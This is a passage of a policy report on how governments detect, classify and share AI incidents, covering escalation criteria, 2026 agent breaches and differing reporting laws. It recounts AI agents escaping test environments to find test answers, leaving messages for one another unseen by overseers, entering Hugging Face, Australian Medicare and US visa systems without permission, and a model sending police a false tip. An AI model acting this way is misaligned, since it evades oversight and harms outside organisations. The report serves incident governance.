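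The paper also gives a formula for the lasting damage, I = (C × N × D) + Cᵣ, where C is the cost per victim, N the number of victims, D the share of the damage that is permanent, and Cᵣ the cost of reaching a new normal. Suppose an AI tool corrupts records at 40 clinics and costs each clinic €50,000. If a fifth of the damage is permanent and new procedures cost €300,000, the lasting damage is €700,000.

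This formula is only an explanation. In the actual test, any D above 0 is enough to continue, so every death qualifies. Officials then decide whether the consequences reach other countries through "interconnection, dependency, or precedent". Precedent is a loose standard, since almost any new kind of failure could set one.

### Ten incidents

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
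| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate | Many small harms across borders |
| Chatbots worsened some users' mental health | Escalate | Harm across borders, including deaths |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated material | Escalate | Severe combined harm to democracy |
| A linked network planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm that is hard to reverse |
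| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe if it became common |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's army reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI did not alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was not a cause |

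In the Grok case, users made about 6,700 images an hour at the peak in January 2026, including some of children. AI was clearly a cause, and no immediate trigger applied. The researchers assessed the images together because they came from the same behavior and setting. They rated the combined harm at level 3, which is too low to escalate under question 5. The case escalated under question 6 because regulators in at least twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. Elsewhere, the researchers write that the combined severity was enough to escalate the case. They also give conflicting reasons for escalating the hacking and mental health cases, though the outcomes stay the same.

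The Moltbook incident is an example of one that ends in an alert. Researchers at the security firm Wiz got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents with permission to spend money. Moltbook fixed the weakness within hours. The actual harm was only level 2 or 3 and was not spreading, but a thief could have caused harm at level 4 or 5, and other platforms might have had the same weakness.

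### Why the ricin plot was discarded

Police in Gujarat arrested a doctor and two other men in November 2025 over an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison from castor beans. Prosecutors have since charged all three, according to Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026). Gomez and colleagues discarded the case at question 1 because they found no public evidence that the men had used AI, and the doctor already knew some toxicology.

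However, Indago (2025), a private assessment of the plot, states that the doctor used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and sources. This is some evidence of AI's role, though it does not establish that ChatGPT gave him information a search engine would not have. The researchers' rule is to keep a case open when the evidence on AI's role is incomplete, so they should not have discarded this one. They ask whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" status, which their rule already comes close to providing. If investigators confirmed that AI had given expert-level help, question 3 would require immediate escalation, even though police had stopped the plot. OpenAI and the Indian authorities have the chat logs that could settle this.

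Discarding the other two cases also raises problems. The researchers don't propose excluding any field, yet they discarded the military case as out of scope, even though it probably involved the worst harm of the ten. They suggest referring such cases to another body and at least keeping a record of them. They also use the Canadian shooting to argue that governments should not wait for confirmed harm, but an official who followed their criteria would not have passed it on.

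### Four ways that rules miss incidents

The researchers say four design patterns lead to missed incidents, the first of which is waiting for confirmed harm. Three of the four categories of critical incident in California's law require some harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only once it has led to death or injury. The fourth category, which doesn't require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

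Rules can also miss harm that builds up across many events. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a thousand separate chatbot conversations each contributed to a different person's breakdown, they would not meet this definition, because each conversation would count as its own incident.

Legal wording causes a different problem. The AI Act counts an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident. To apply that at two in the morning, an engineer would need to know every such obligation and what breaks it. The researchers recommend measurable substitutes and point to DORA as a model. As they describe it, a financial firm's computer incident is "major" if it affects a critical service and crosses several numerical thresholds:

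- more than 10% of users or more than 100,000 clients affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in at least two EU countries
- a financial impact of more than €100,000

An engineer can check most of these on a dashboard. A similar list is harder to write for emotional dependence on a chatbot, which has no agreed unit of measurement, and the researchers want clinicians to help define one. Their own severity scale was of little use for rating psychological harm, and it gives no extra weight to harm to children.

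The fourth pattern is treating continuing harm as a single event. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to weaken users' grip on reality or their own judgement. It found severe potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild potential in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Harm like this is always present in many countries, so question 6 would keep it escalated permanently.

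Banks have a similar problem with fraud, which never stops, and they respond when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. At present, each AI company in effect sets its own baseline. If governments instead accepted a baseline of 0.07% and allowed it to rise by a fifth, they would not have to notify each other of a rate of 0.08%, but they would for 0.09%. Accepting any baseline would be politically difficult, since it would mean tolerating harm to hundreds of thousands of people.

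### When definitions or data are missing

Gomez and colleagues argue that better triggers will not help unless governments first agree on definitions and can get the data. No single company can tell whether the same behavior is appearing in its competitors' models, so some central body would have to answer much of question 4. Even data from every AI company would not have revealed the Russian campaign, because three of its four linked incidents left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems. Investigators connected the incidents through intelligence work, journalism and media audits. By then the 90-day period could have expired, and the criteria include no way to reopen it.

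Answering question 6 also requires judging whether the affected country can cope, which nobody can do in an emergency without information gathered beforehand. Under the health regulations, countries report every year on 15 capacities, using 35 indicators, but governments have no equivalent for AI.

The argument is convincing for manipulation and psychological harm but much weaker for a stolen model, because a developer can recognise a theft without an international definition of harm. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado themselves list immediate triggers among the steps that governments can take now. They also accept that imperfect working definitions would be useful at once, as they have been for national cyber teams.

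### What a stronger test would need

The same people wrote the criteria, chose the ten incidents and judged, mostly from public accounts, how each criterion applied. Such a walkthrough is good for finding gaps, and this one revealed several, but it cannot show how often the criteria would give the right answer, because nobody independently decided what the right answers were. The sample is also effectively smaller than ten, since the propaganda network is part of the Russian campaign.

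A better test would fix the criteria first and then draw incidents at random, including many routine ones. Officials in several countries would classify them separately, using only what was known on the first day, while a different panel judged which ones had needed a foreign response. This would reveal false alarms, which the original test barely covered, as well as missed incidents. It would also show whether different governments classify the same incident the same way.

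Showing that the criteria rarely miss incidents that deserve escalation would take far more than ten cases. If they caught all of five such incidents chosen at random, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. To rule out a miss rate above 5%, they would have to catch 59 out of 59. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently, and they recommend exercises with policymakers, developers and the public.

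### Other thresholds

Few other proposals include a usable test, and the US-China channel has no agreed threshold. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cross-border notice when a cyber incident affects two or more member states. That is easy to check, but a theft from one company would not qualify until it affected a second country. The Future Society distinguishes contained incidents from emergencies, which need immediate national or even international intervention, and crises, which cause large-scale harm. This scale helps describe events, but officials would still need a way to decide when an incident had become an emergency.

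Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a much lower threshold for companies' reports to their own government. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. For instance, if the case stated that the model could not help a non-expert exploit software flaws, the developer would have to report a single instance of it doing so, even if nobody was harmed.

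This would be too sensitive to use as a rule for notifying other governments, because each notice would point to a weakness in a model's defences. It also covers only extreme threats to national security, so it would miss the Grok images. But it could supply the early information that question 3 depends on. A developer would tell its own government within a day that a model had given expert-level help with a weapon, and that government could then warn others before anyone had built the weapon.

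## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how governments learned of them

Ortega's rule would require a developer to tell its own government within 24 hours when an event undermines a safety claim. In 2026, two leading developers sometimes took weeks or months just to notice what their AI agents had done. In three cases, an agent that an American company was training or testing entered or used an outside organisation's systems without being told to.

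| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare statistics | US visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | From 10 July | 19 June | One in May, 19 in August |
| When the developer noticed | 19 July; it made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 12 August | Late September |
| Who told which government | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI also notified EU authorities | OpenAI emailed an Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach | Anthropic told the US State Department on 8 October, at least five weeks after the last application |
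| When the public knew | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 23 September | 9 October |

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its released products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out of their closed test environment and searched the internet for the answers to the test. From 10 July, they entered Hugging Face's systems as part of this search, ran programs on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

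In late May, before the Hugging Face breach, an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 5 July, security staff began investigating an outage that the agents had caused. The people in charge did not know that agents had been leaving messages for one another. They closed the gaps they knew about and testing resumed, but by 8 July the agents had reached the internet again. Even if a law had required companies to report near misses, a government might not have learned of any of this, because the managers responsible for reporting did not yet understand the significance of these events.

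Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, when it did not yet know who was responsible, and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. The company connected its agents to the intrusion the next day, then told Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July.

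For at least four days, then, investigators had a report of a skilled attack by an autonomous agent but could not attribute it to anyone. A foreign government could have mistaken such an intrusion for an attack by a hostile state. A hotline would not have helped, because OpenAI could not have told Washington that the intrusion was an accident until it knew that its own agents were involved.

Hugging Face did not publicly name the agencies it had notified. On 23 July, The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had contacted the White House or the federal cybersecurity agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI's first post acknowledging its role (OpenAI, 2026) describes work with Hugging Face and outside advisers but does not mention notifying any government.

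### An email to a public inbox

The Australian breach came three weeks before the one at Hugging Face, but the Australian government learned of it much later. OpenAI researchers had asked an internal agent to study medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The portal holds statistics and other non-sensitive information. In September the government said it had no evidence that the agent had seen personal information (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

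Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November:

- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, which it found by going back over billions of past agent runs.
- **10 September:** At 2.42 am, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the message that day.
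- **11 September:** Staff found it in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** After a weekend and some testing, they confirmed that the portal had a weakness. Coker reports that the Australian Cyber Security Centre heard about the incident the same day.
- **19 September:** The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

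Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach from New York on 23 September, during the UN General Assembly. Officials had worried that OpenAI might announce it before the government was ready. Other governments could learn of it from the news.

OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 days, then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. The news took another nine days to reach the top of the government. A duty to report immediately could have removed most of the 29-day delay, but only better monitoring at OpenAI or Services Australia could have detected the breach sooner.

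Incident sharing might have shortened them too. It was public knowledge from 21 July that OpenAI's agents had been getting into other organisations' systems. If governments had also been told what traces those agents leave in server records, Services Australia could have searched its own records in July, as the Malaysian team did in the earlier example. This assumes that the agents left similar traces in both places, which is uncertain.

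The nine-day delay matters for international sharing because Australia's AI Safety Institute belongs to the network of institutes and could not have alerted its nine counterparts before 19 September, even if the network had had a procedure for doing so. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, explains why the message moved slowly. Australia had designed and tested its procedures for malicious cyberattacks, and staff did not raise the incident's wider implications early because they were unsure whether it was anything new.

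The review also called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such events. It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Albanese said OpenAI had been "very constructive and open" since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

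On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Accepting them did not create any new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

### Would the eight criteria have passed it on?

A test by an American developer had reached another state's computers, and the criteria of Gomez, Ball and colleagues should be able to handle such an event. Nobody has published an official assessment of the Medicare breach under those criteria, so the answers here are judgements based on public facts.

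| Question | Likely answer | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help to cause it? | Yes | Certain; OpenAI confirmed it |
| 2. Is it in scope? | Yes | Certain; the portal is civilian |
| 3. Does an immediate trigger apply? | No | Fairly certain for September, doubtful for June |
| 4. Does it share a cause with other incidents? | Probably | Uncertain; it may not have been the same model or fault |
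| 5. Was the harm severe or catastrophic? | No | Fairly certain |
| 6. Does its spread call for action? | Escalate if officials group it with Hugging Face | Depends on question 4 |
| 7. Did irreversible harm affect other countries? | Possibly | Very uncertain |
| 8. Was it a near miss that others could repeat? | Probably, which means an alert | Fairly certain that others could repeat it, less so that it could have been severe |

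Part of Question 3 is whether the developer can confirm that it can correct or stop its system. In June, OpenAI did not know that there was anything to stop. By September, it had found no sign that the agent still had access to the portal. The Hugging Face timeline suggests that even a sincere confirmation could be wrong. If an official had asked on 6 July, OpenAI might have said that it had closed the gaps, but its agents got out again two days later.

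The outcome depends mostly on question 4. The Medicare breach and the start of the Hugging Face intrusion were 21 days apart, within the 30 days that the criteria allow for incidents with a shared technical component. Both involved internal OpenAI models with reduced safeguards. If officials counted from the dates the incidents became known outside OpenAI, 21 July and 10 September, the gap would be 51 days, too long for that window. The incidents might still fit the longer window for the same behavior in different models.

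If officials grouped the two incidents, they would have confirmed harm in two countries, since the agents had also compromised OpenAI's own systems in the United States. Question 6 would then lead to an international response, however slight the harm. If officials treated the incidents separately, the harm from the Australian breach was confined to Australia and had stopped. It is debatable whether reading non-sensitive files counts as harm under the OECD's definition. If it doesn't, the breach was a hazard or near miss, and the response would depend on question 8.

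The answer to Question 7 could change the result back to escalation. Some of the effect is permanent because Australia cannot undo the reading of the non-public files, and the criteria count "precedent" as a consequence for other countries. This was the first incident of its kind in Australia, so an official who wanted to escalate it could do so, but another could argue that an incident involving statistics files sets a weak precedent.

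Under question 8, other developers' systems can clearly fail in the same way. Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). It is less clear whether the Australian breach could have been severe. An agent with the same skills might have entered a system containing patient records, but investigators had found no sign that this one got beyond the portal into the agency's wider network.

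The criteria therefore seem to require at least an alert to other governments. In July or August, the United States was the natural country to send it, since the developer was there and the Australian government did not know what had happened. But American officials could not have applied any of the criteria's questions without a report from OpenAI.

### The gaps in existing reporting laws

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to file such a report in the United States. Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has broken out. No breakout so far has clearly met California's narrow definition of a critical incident, and laws in New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition from 2027.

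California officials judged that the Hugging Face case fell below their threshold. OpenAI told EU authorities about it, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules did not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated with OpenAI's agreement. GovAI considers such voluntary investigations useful but too limited in scope, since they left important questions unanswered.

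The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened its own investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report at all. Nobody died or was injured, and the breach did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously damage property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The Next Web also questions whether the rules cover an internal model that the developer never releases. OpenAI may have sent European officials the report partly because it preferred not to test these arguments.

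GovAI makes seven recommendations, and the 2026 incidents are good evidence for most of them. It recommends that compulsory reports cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. All three agents were in training or testing at the time of their incidents. GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which could have let Hugging Face identify the developer days earlier, and for rules on which data developers must keep. OpenAI was able to find the Medicare breach two months later only because it still had records of its old runs.

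The remaining proposals are independent investigations of serious cases, trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and plans to fix failures, with checks that companies follow them. None of the seven proposals would have the government that receives a report tell another government about it. They would still help international sharing, because American officials may now have no report to pass on.

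### Twenty visa applications and the White House's demand

Anthropic's incident did less damage than either of OpenAI's, but it had more effect on American policy. Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's public website and submitted that instead. It filed one incomplete application in May and 19 in August, according to Hoefer. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

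Anthropic discovered this in late September, one to four months after it happened, and told the department perhaps two weeks later, on 8 October. The company published its own account the following evening. It also disclosed that a model had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide in July. The police heard from Anthropic only in early October and complained about the delay.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded with a statement that every AI company must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the damage and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the task force added. Until then, the administration had called its approach voluntary. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduced the statement in full.

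It is unclear how far the demand binds anyone. The task force named no penalties or means of enforcement, and did not define "incident". It cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading American developers, but no statute. Companies that depend on government contracts and goodwill may comply anyway, and the task force said it would not tolerate late notices.

The details depend on the reporting process that Emil Michael is designing. The day after the task force gave him that job, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate advanced agents. Hoefer describes a new category in them, the "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises its operator's limits or oversight. The category includes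 incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused mainly by an outsider's hidden instructions.

The Hugging Face intrusion easily fits this definition, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications do too. The Medicare breach is less clear, because the barrier the agent got past belonged to Services Australia. The breach would be a control incident only if the agent had also broken a limit OpenAI had set, such as a rule against entering systems without permission.

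The practices also define a control near miss, an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. Developers can report incidents and near misses to the three agencies. If they do, the United States will have the detailed accounts of causes that other governments lack.

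The American terms do not match the international ones. If an agent escapes a test environment and harms nobody, the escape is a control incident under the American terms but only a hazard under the OECD's definitions. If the United States agreed to share "incidents" with a country that uses the OECD's terms, each side could expect a different set of reports. The two governments would need to agree on a definition in advance or list the kinds of events they mean.

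### Does any of this reach other governments?

In its statement, the task force did not promise to inform foreign governments or explicitly ask companies to do so. It did tell Anthropic to be fully transparent with "the entities involved and the public". Applied to the Medicare case, that wording could require OpenAI to tell Services Australia at once, since the agency was the entity involved. A third country whose portals had the same weakness would get no warning except through the press.

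The three American agencies could share reports with other governments through contacts they already have. CISA works with national cyber teams abroad, NIST houses the American member of the network of AI safety institutes, and the NSA exchanges intelligence with Australia through the Five Eyes alliance. If a developer voluntarily sent a report to one of these agencies, it could reach the Australian government in a day if the agency chose to pass it on. Each agency would choose what to send and to whom, relying on existing habits of cooperation.

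The United States' clearest commitment to tell another government about AI incidents is the channel it agreed with China. As of 17 November, neither side had said publicly who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A similar promise to Australia would have helped little on 19 June, because OpenAI did not discover the breach until August. After that, it could have given Australia a month's earlier warning, but only if OpenAI had told Washington promptly.

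## Reporting one incident to many governments, and proposals to report once

A developer that wants to report an incident promptly has to work out which governments to tell, by when and in what form. The rules differ so much that a company might have to report the theft of a model in Brussels and Shanghai but not in Sacramento. These differences affect international sharing because a government can only pass on a report it has received. Report-once proposals would let a company file one report, which the receiving body would forward to every authority entitled to it.

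### What a frontier developer has to report in December 2026

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident that the model caused or probably caused, or the theft of its weights | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Seven items at first, the root cause later |
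| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A leak of personal data that puts people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Type and size of the leak, likely effects, remedies |
| California | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; a catastrophe; some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use |
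| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority | Same as California |
| White House demand | "Incidents involving their models", with no definition | Immediately | Not settled | Not settled |
| China's generative AI rules | Illegal content and misuse by users | No number of hours | The relevant authorities | What happened and who misused the service |
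| China's network security rules | A network incident in the top three of four grades | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's authority and the police | System affected, harm, measures taken, suspected cause |

The AI Act requires reports only "without undue delay". The deadlines in days come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). A signatory's first report gives the dates, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any advice for the authorities. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since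 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Illinois has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2028 as the start of the core duties, including incident reporting. The fines for failing to report are small for companies of this size. New York's are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

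*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers countries other than the United States and China. In Israel, for example, it finds three provisions on serious incidents. It treats the GDPR as a model of a mature reporting duty because the regulation combines a deadline, a named authority and fines. The White House's demand falls far short of that standard.

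### A theft discovered on Monday at 9:00

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has customers in all of these places. At 9:00 on Monday 11 January 2027, an engineer finds that a thief has used the account of an employee in the Shanghai office to copy the weights of the company's best model. The thief also took a file of conversations with a few hundred European users. On Wednesday at 14:00, the company learns that someone has used the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and that a patient died as a result.

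| Due, in San Francisco time | Recipient | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 11 January, at once | Federal officials | The White House's demand |
| Monday 11 January, 13:00 | Shanghai's internet regulator | The break-in, if it falls in the top three grades |
| Thursday 14 January, 9:00 | A European data protection authority | The leaked conversations |
| Thursday 14 January, 14:00 | The police or another suitable authority | The attack, if more lives are in imminent danger |
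| Saturday 16 January | EU AI Office | The theft |
| Saturday 16 January, 14:00 | New York | The death |
| Saturday 23 January | EU AI Office | The death, unless the first report covered it |
| Thursday 28 January | California | The death |

The earliest deadline set by law is China's, at 5:00 on Tuesday morning in Shanghai. If nobody had died or been injured, the company would not have had to report the incident to California or New York, even though its headquarters are in San Francisco. If the hospital were in Brazil, none of these rules would require the company to tell the Brazilian government, which would have to hear of the incident from a government that had received a report.

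The definitions differ most on whether an incident must cause harm. Under the EU code, the theft of a model's weights is a serious cybersecurity breach as soon as the company has reasonable grounds to suspect it, whether a person or the model itself took them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the same theft only if it results in "death or bodily injury".

California's rule is broader than the EU code on deception. It has a category for models that deceive their developers, which doesn't require harm, and the EU code has no such category. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that a clause like this can determine whether a company has to report anything before harm occurs.

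The deadlines also run from different moments. New York's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that a critical incident has occurred, while California's 15 days start when it discovers one. A company whose lawyers spend a week debating whether the theft caused the death could argue in California that it had not yet discovered a critical incident, but that would be much harder to argue in New York.

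Unclear rules on when companies must report have already affected what European officials receive. In September 2026, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, disagreeing with Fischer and Presta, but that the duty may not cover future incidents of this kind.

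### Four ways to reduce the paperwork

The simplest remedy is a common form that the company still sends to each government separately. California and New York already ask for the same four items, and the EU code lists nine, including the root cause. Two of those four, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, have no direct equivalent in the EU list, so a form with eleven fields would satisfy all three jurisdictions.

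Governments would have to agree on those fields but could keep their own triggers and deadlines. CSET, an American research centre, proposed a standardised framework for compulsory and voluntary reports in 2024. The OECD common reporting framework is an obvious starting point for an international form. Officials abroad could misread a report if the form leaves out small details. The template that the Commission published for general-purpose models in November 2025 had no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An official in Canberra who received a copy might mistake a first guess about the cause for a finding.

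A portal that forwards reports would require more of governments, which would have to choose someone to run it, pay for it and agree on who may receive which kind of report. But it could alert several governments at once without any of them having to decide to share. If OpenAI had filed its report on the Medicare breach through a portal with the right address for Australia, the message would not have sat in an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

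With a lead authority, the company reports to one regulator, which informs the others. The GDPR works this way for a company with a main office in the EU. A company without any establishment there has to notify the authority in every member state where affected people live. If the Monday thief's few hundred victims lived in 20 member states, one row of the table could become 20 reports. The EU has moved towards a single recipient for AI too. Under a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, a defined class of providers reports directly to the AI Office instead of through member states, with the same deadlines, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Other governments depend on the lead authority to pass reports on quickly, so a slow one would delay them all.

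Mutual recognition lets a company satisfy one government's rule by complying with another's. California's law, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, allows the state to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) has a similar clause but requires that the state receive a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities. Without that condition, a government that recognises another's rule could receive less information than before.

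Guidance documents qualify, so a state might accept even the voluntary practices that American agencies published in October 2026 if it judged their standards strict enough. Neither state accepts foreign laws, so a report to the European Union would not count as a report to California.

New York's law also lets the state office send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, whereas California's law lists American recipients. Read broadly, New York's wording could include a foreign government, though the legislature probably had other American agencies in mind.

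### How far finance and cybersecurity have got

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, has made the most progress on a common form. It published the final version of its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, or FIRE, in April 2025. Banks can use it to report cyberattacks and other operational failures to regulators in several countries. The draft had 99 fields, 51 of them optional. Regulators may adopt all of FIRE, part of it or none, and they keep their own deadlines and thresholds. This flexibility made agreement easier, but a bank gains little until the regulators it deals with start using the form.

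In a 2023 report, the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies, and recommended common definitions, deadlines and forms. Under a 2022 law on critical infrastructure, a company can skip a separate report to the cybersecurity agency CISA if it has given another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time and the two agencies have an agreement. CISA proposed the detailed rules in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing them and moved its target to May 2026.

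The EU's plan comes closest to letting organizations report an incident once. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under six sets of rules. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the six, which include the GDPR, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive and DORA, the law on computer failures in finance, but not the AI Act. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run the portal and forward each report to the right national authorities. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the plan would not change what triggers a report under NIS2, what the report must contain or when it is due.

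In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE calls for the portal to cover the AI Act too, with one template for all reports. It also objects to mismatched deadlines, which it says force companies to file premature updates.

Building the portal looks technically feasible. More than 150 people from member states attended a workshop in February 2026, and the workshop notes in the Council of the European Union's *Single-entry point for incident reporting* (2026) conclude that the technology can accommodate different legal and national requirements. The politics have been harder, and a 2026 working paper from the Council of the EU proposed replacing the portal with a public website that would tell companies when, where and how to report. Member states would remain the only direct recipients of reports. Companies could use the website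 to find the right form, but they would still have to send every report themselves.

CENTR, an association of national internet domain registries, opposes a single European portal and would prefer national ones. It complains that member states have been watering down the national portals to "information points" as well. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position includes a new approach to reporting cyber and data incidents, and negotiations with the European Parliament come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Companies therefore still have no European portal for reporting cyber incidents once, and the planned portal would not have covered the AI Office.

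### Is one report better than several?

The best argument for reporting once is that a company must file most of its reports while it is busiest dealing with the incident. Six of the eight notices in the Monday example are due by Saturday. The few engineers who can explain the theft would have to answer questions for each notice while also trying to stop the thief from getting back in.

A portal alone would mostly save lawyers from typing the same facts again. If every authority kept its own trigger for reporting, lawyers would still have to decide whether the theft met each one. Common definitions would save more time, as would a rule that a short first notice satisfies every authority for the first few days.

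Reports on a common form would also be easier to compare, but governments could have that benefit without building a portal.

The portal could also fail during a crisis, or attackers could break into it. Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting* warns of a "single point of failure" and of the sensitive data that ENISA would keep so that companies could retrieve their old reports. To guard against outages, the proposal requires a pilot phase before the portal opens and another way to file when it is down, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*.

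Stored data is a more serious problem for AI, because the reports might describe how to defeat a model's safeguards. The operator could delete each report after forwarding it, or companies could encrypt reports so that only the final recipients could read them. With encryption, though, the operator could no longer check whether a report was complete or notice that three companies had described the same attack.

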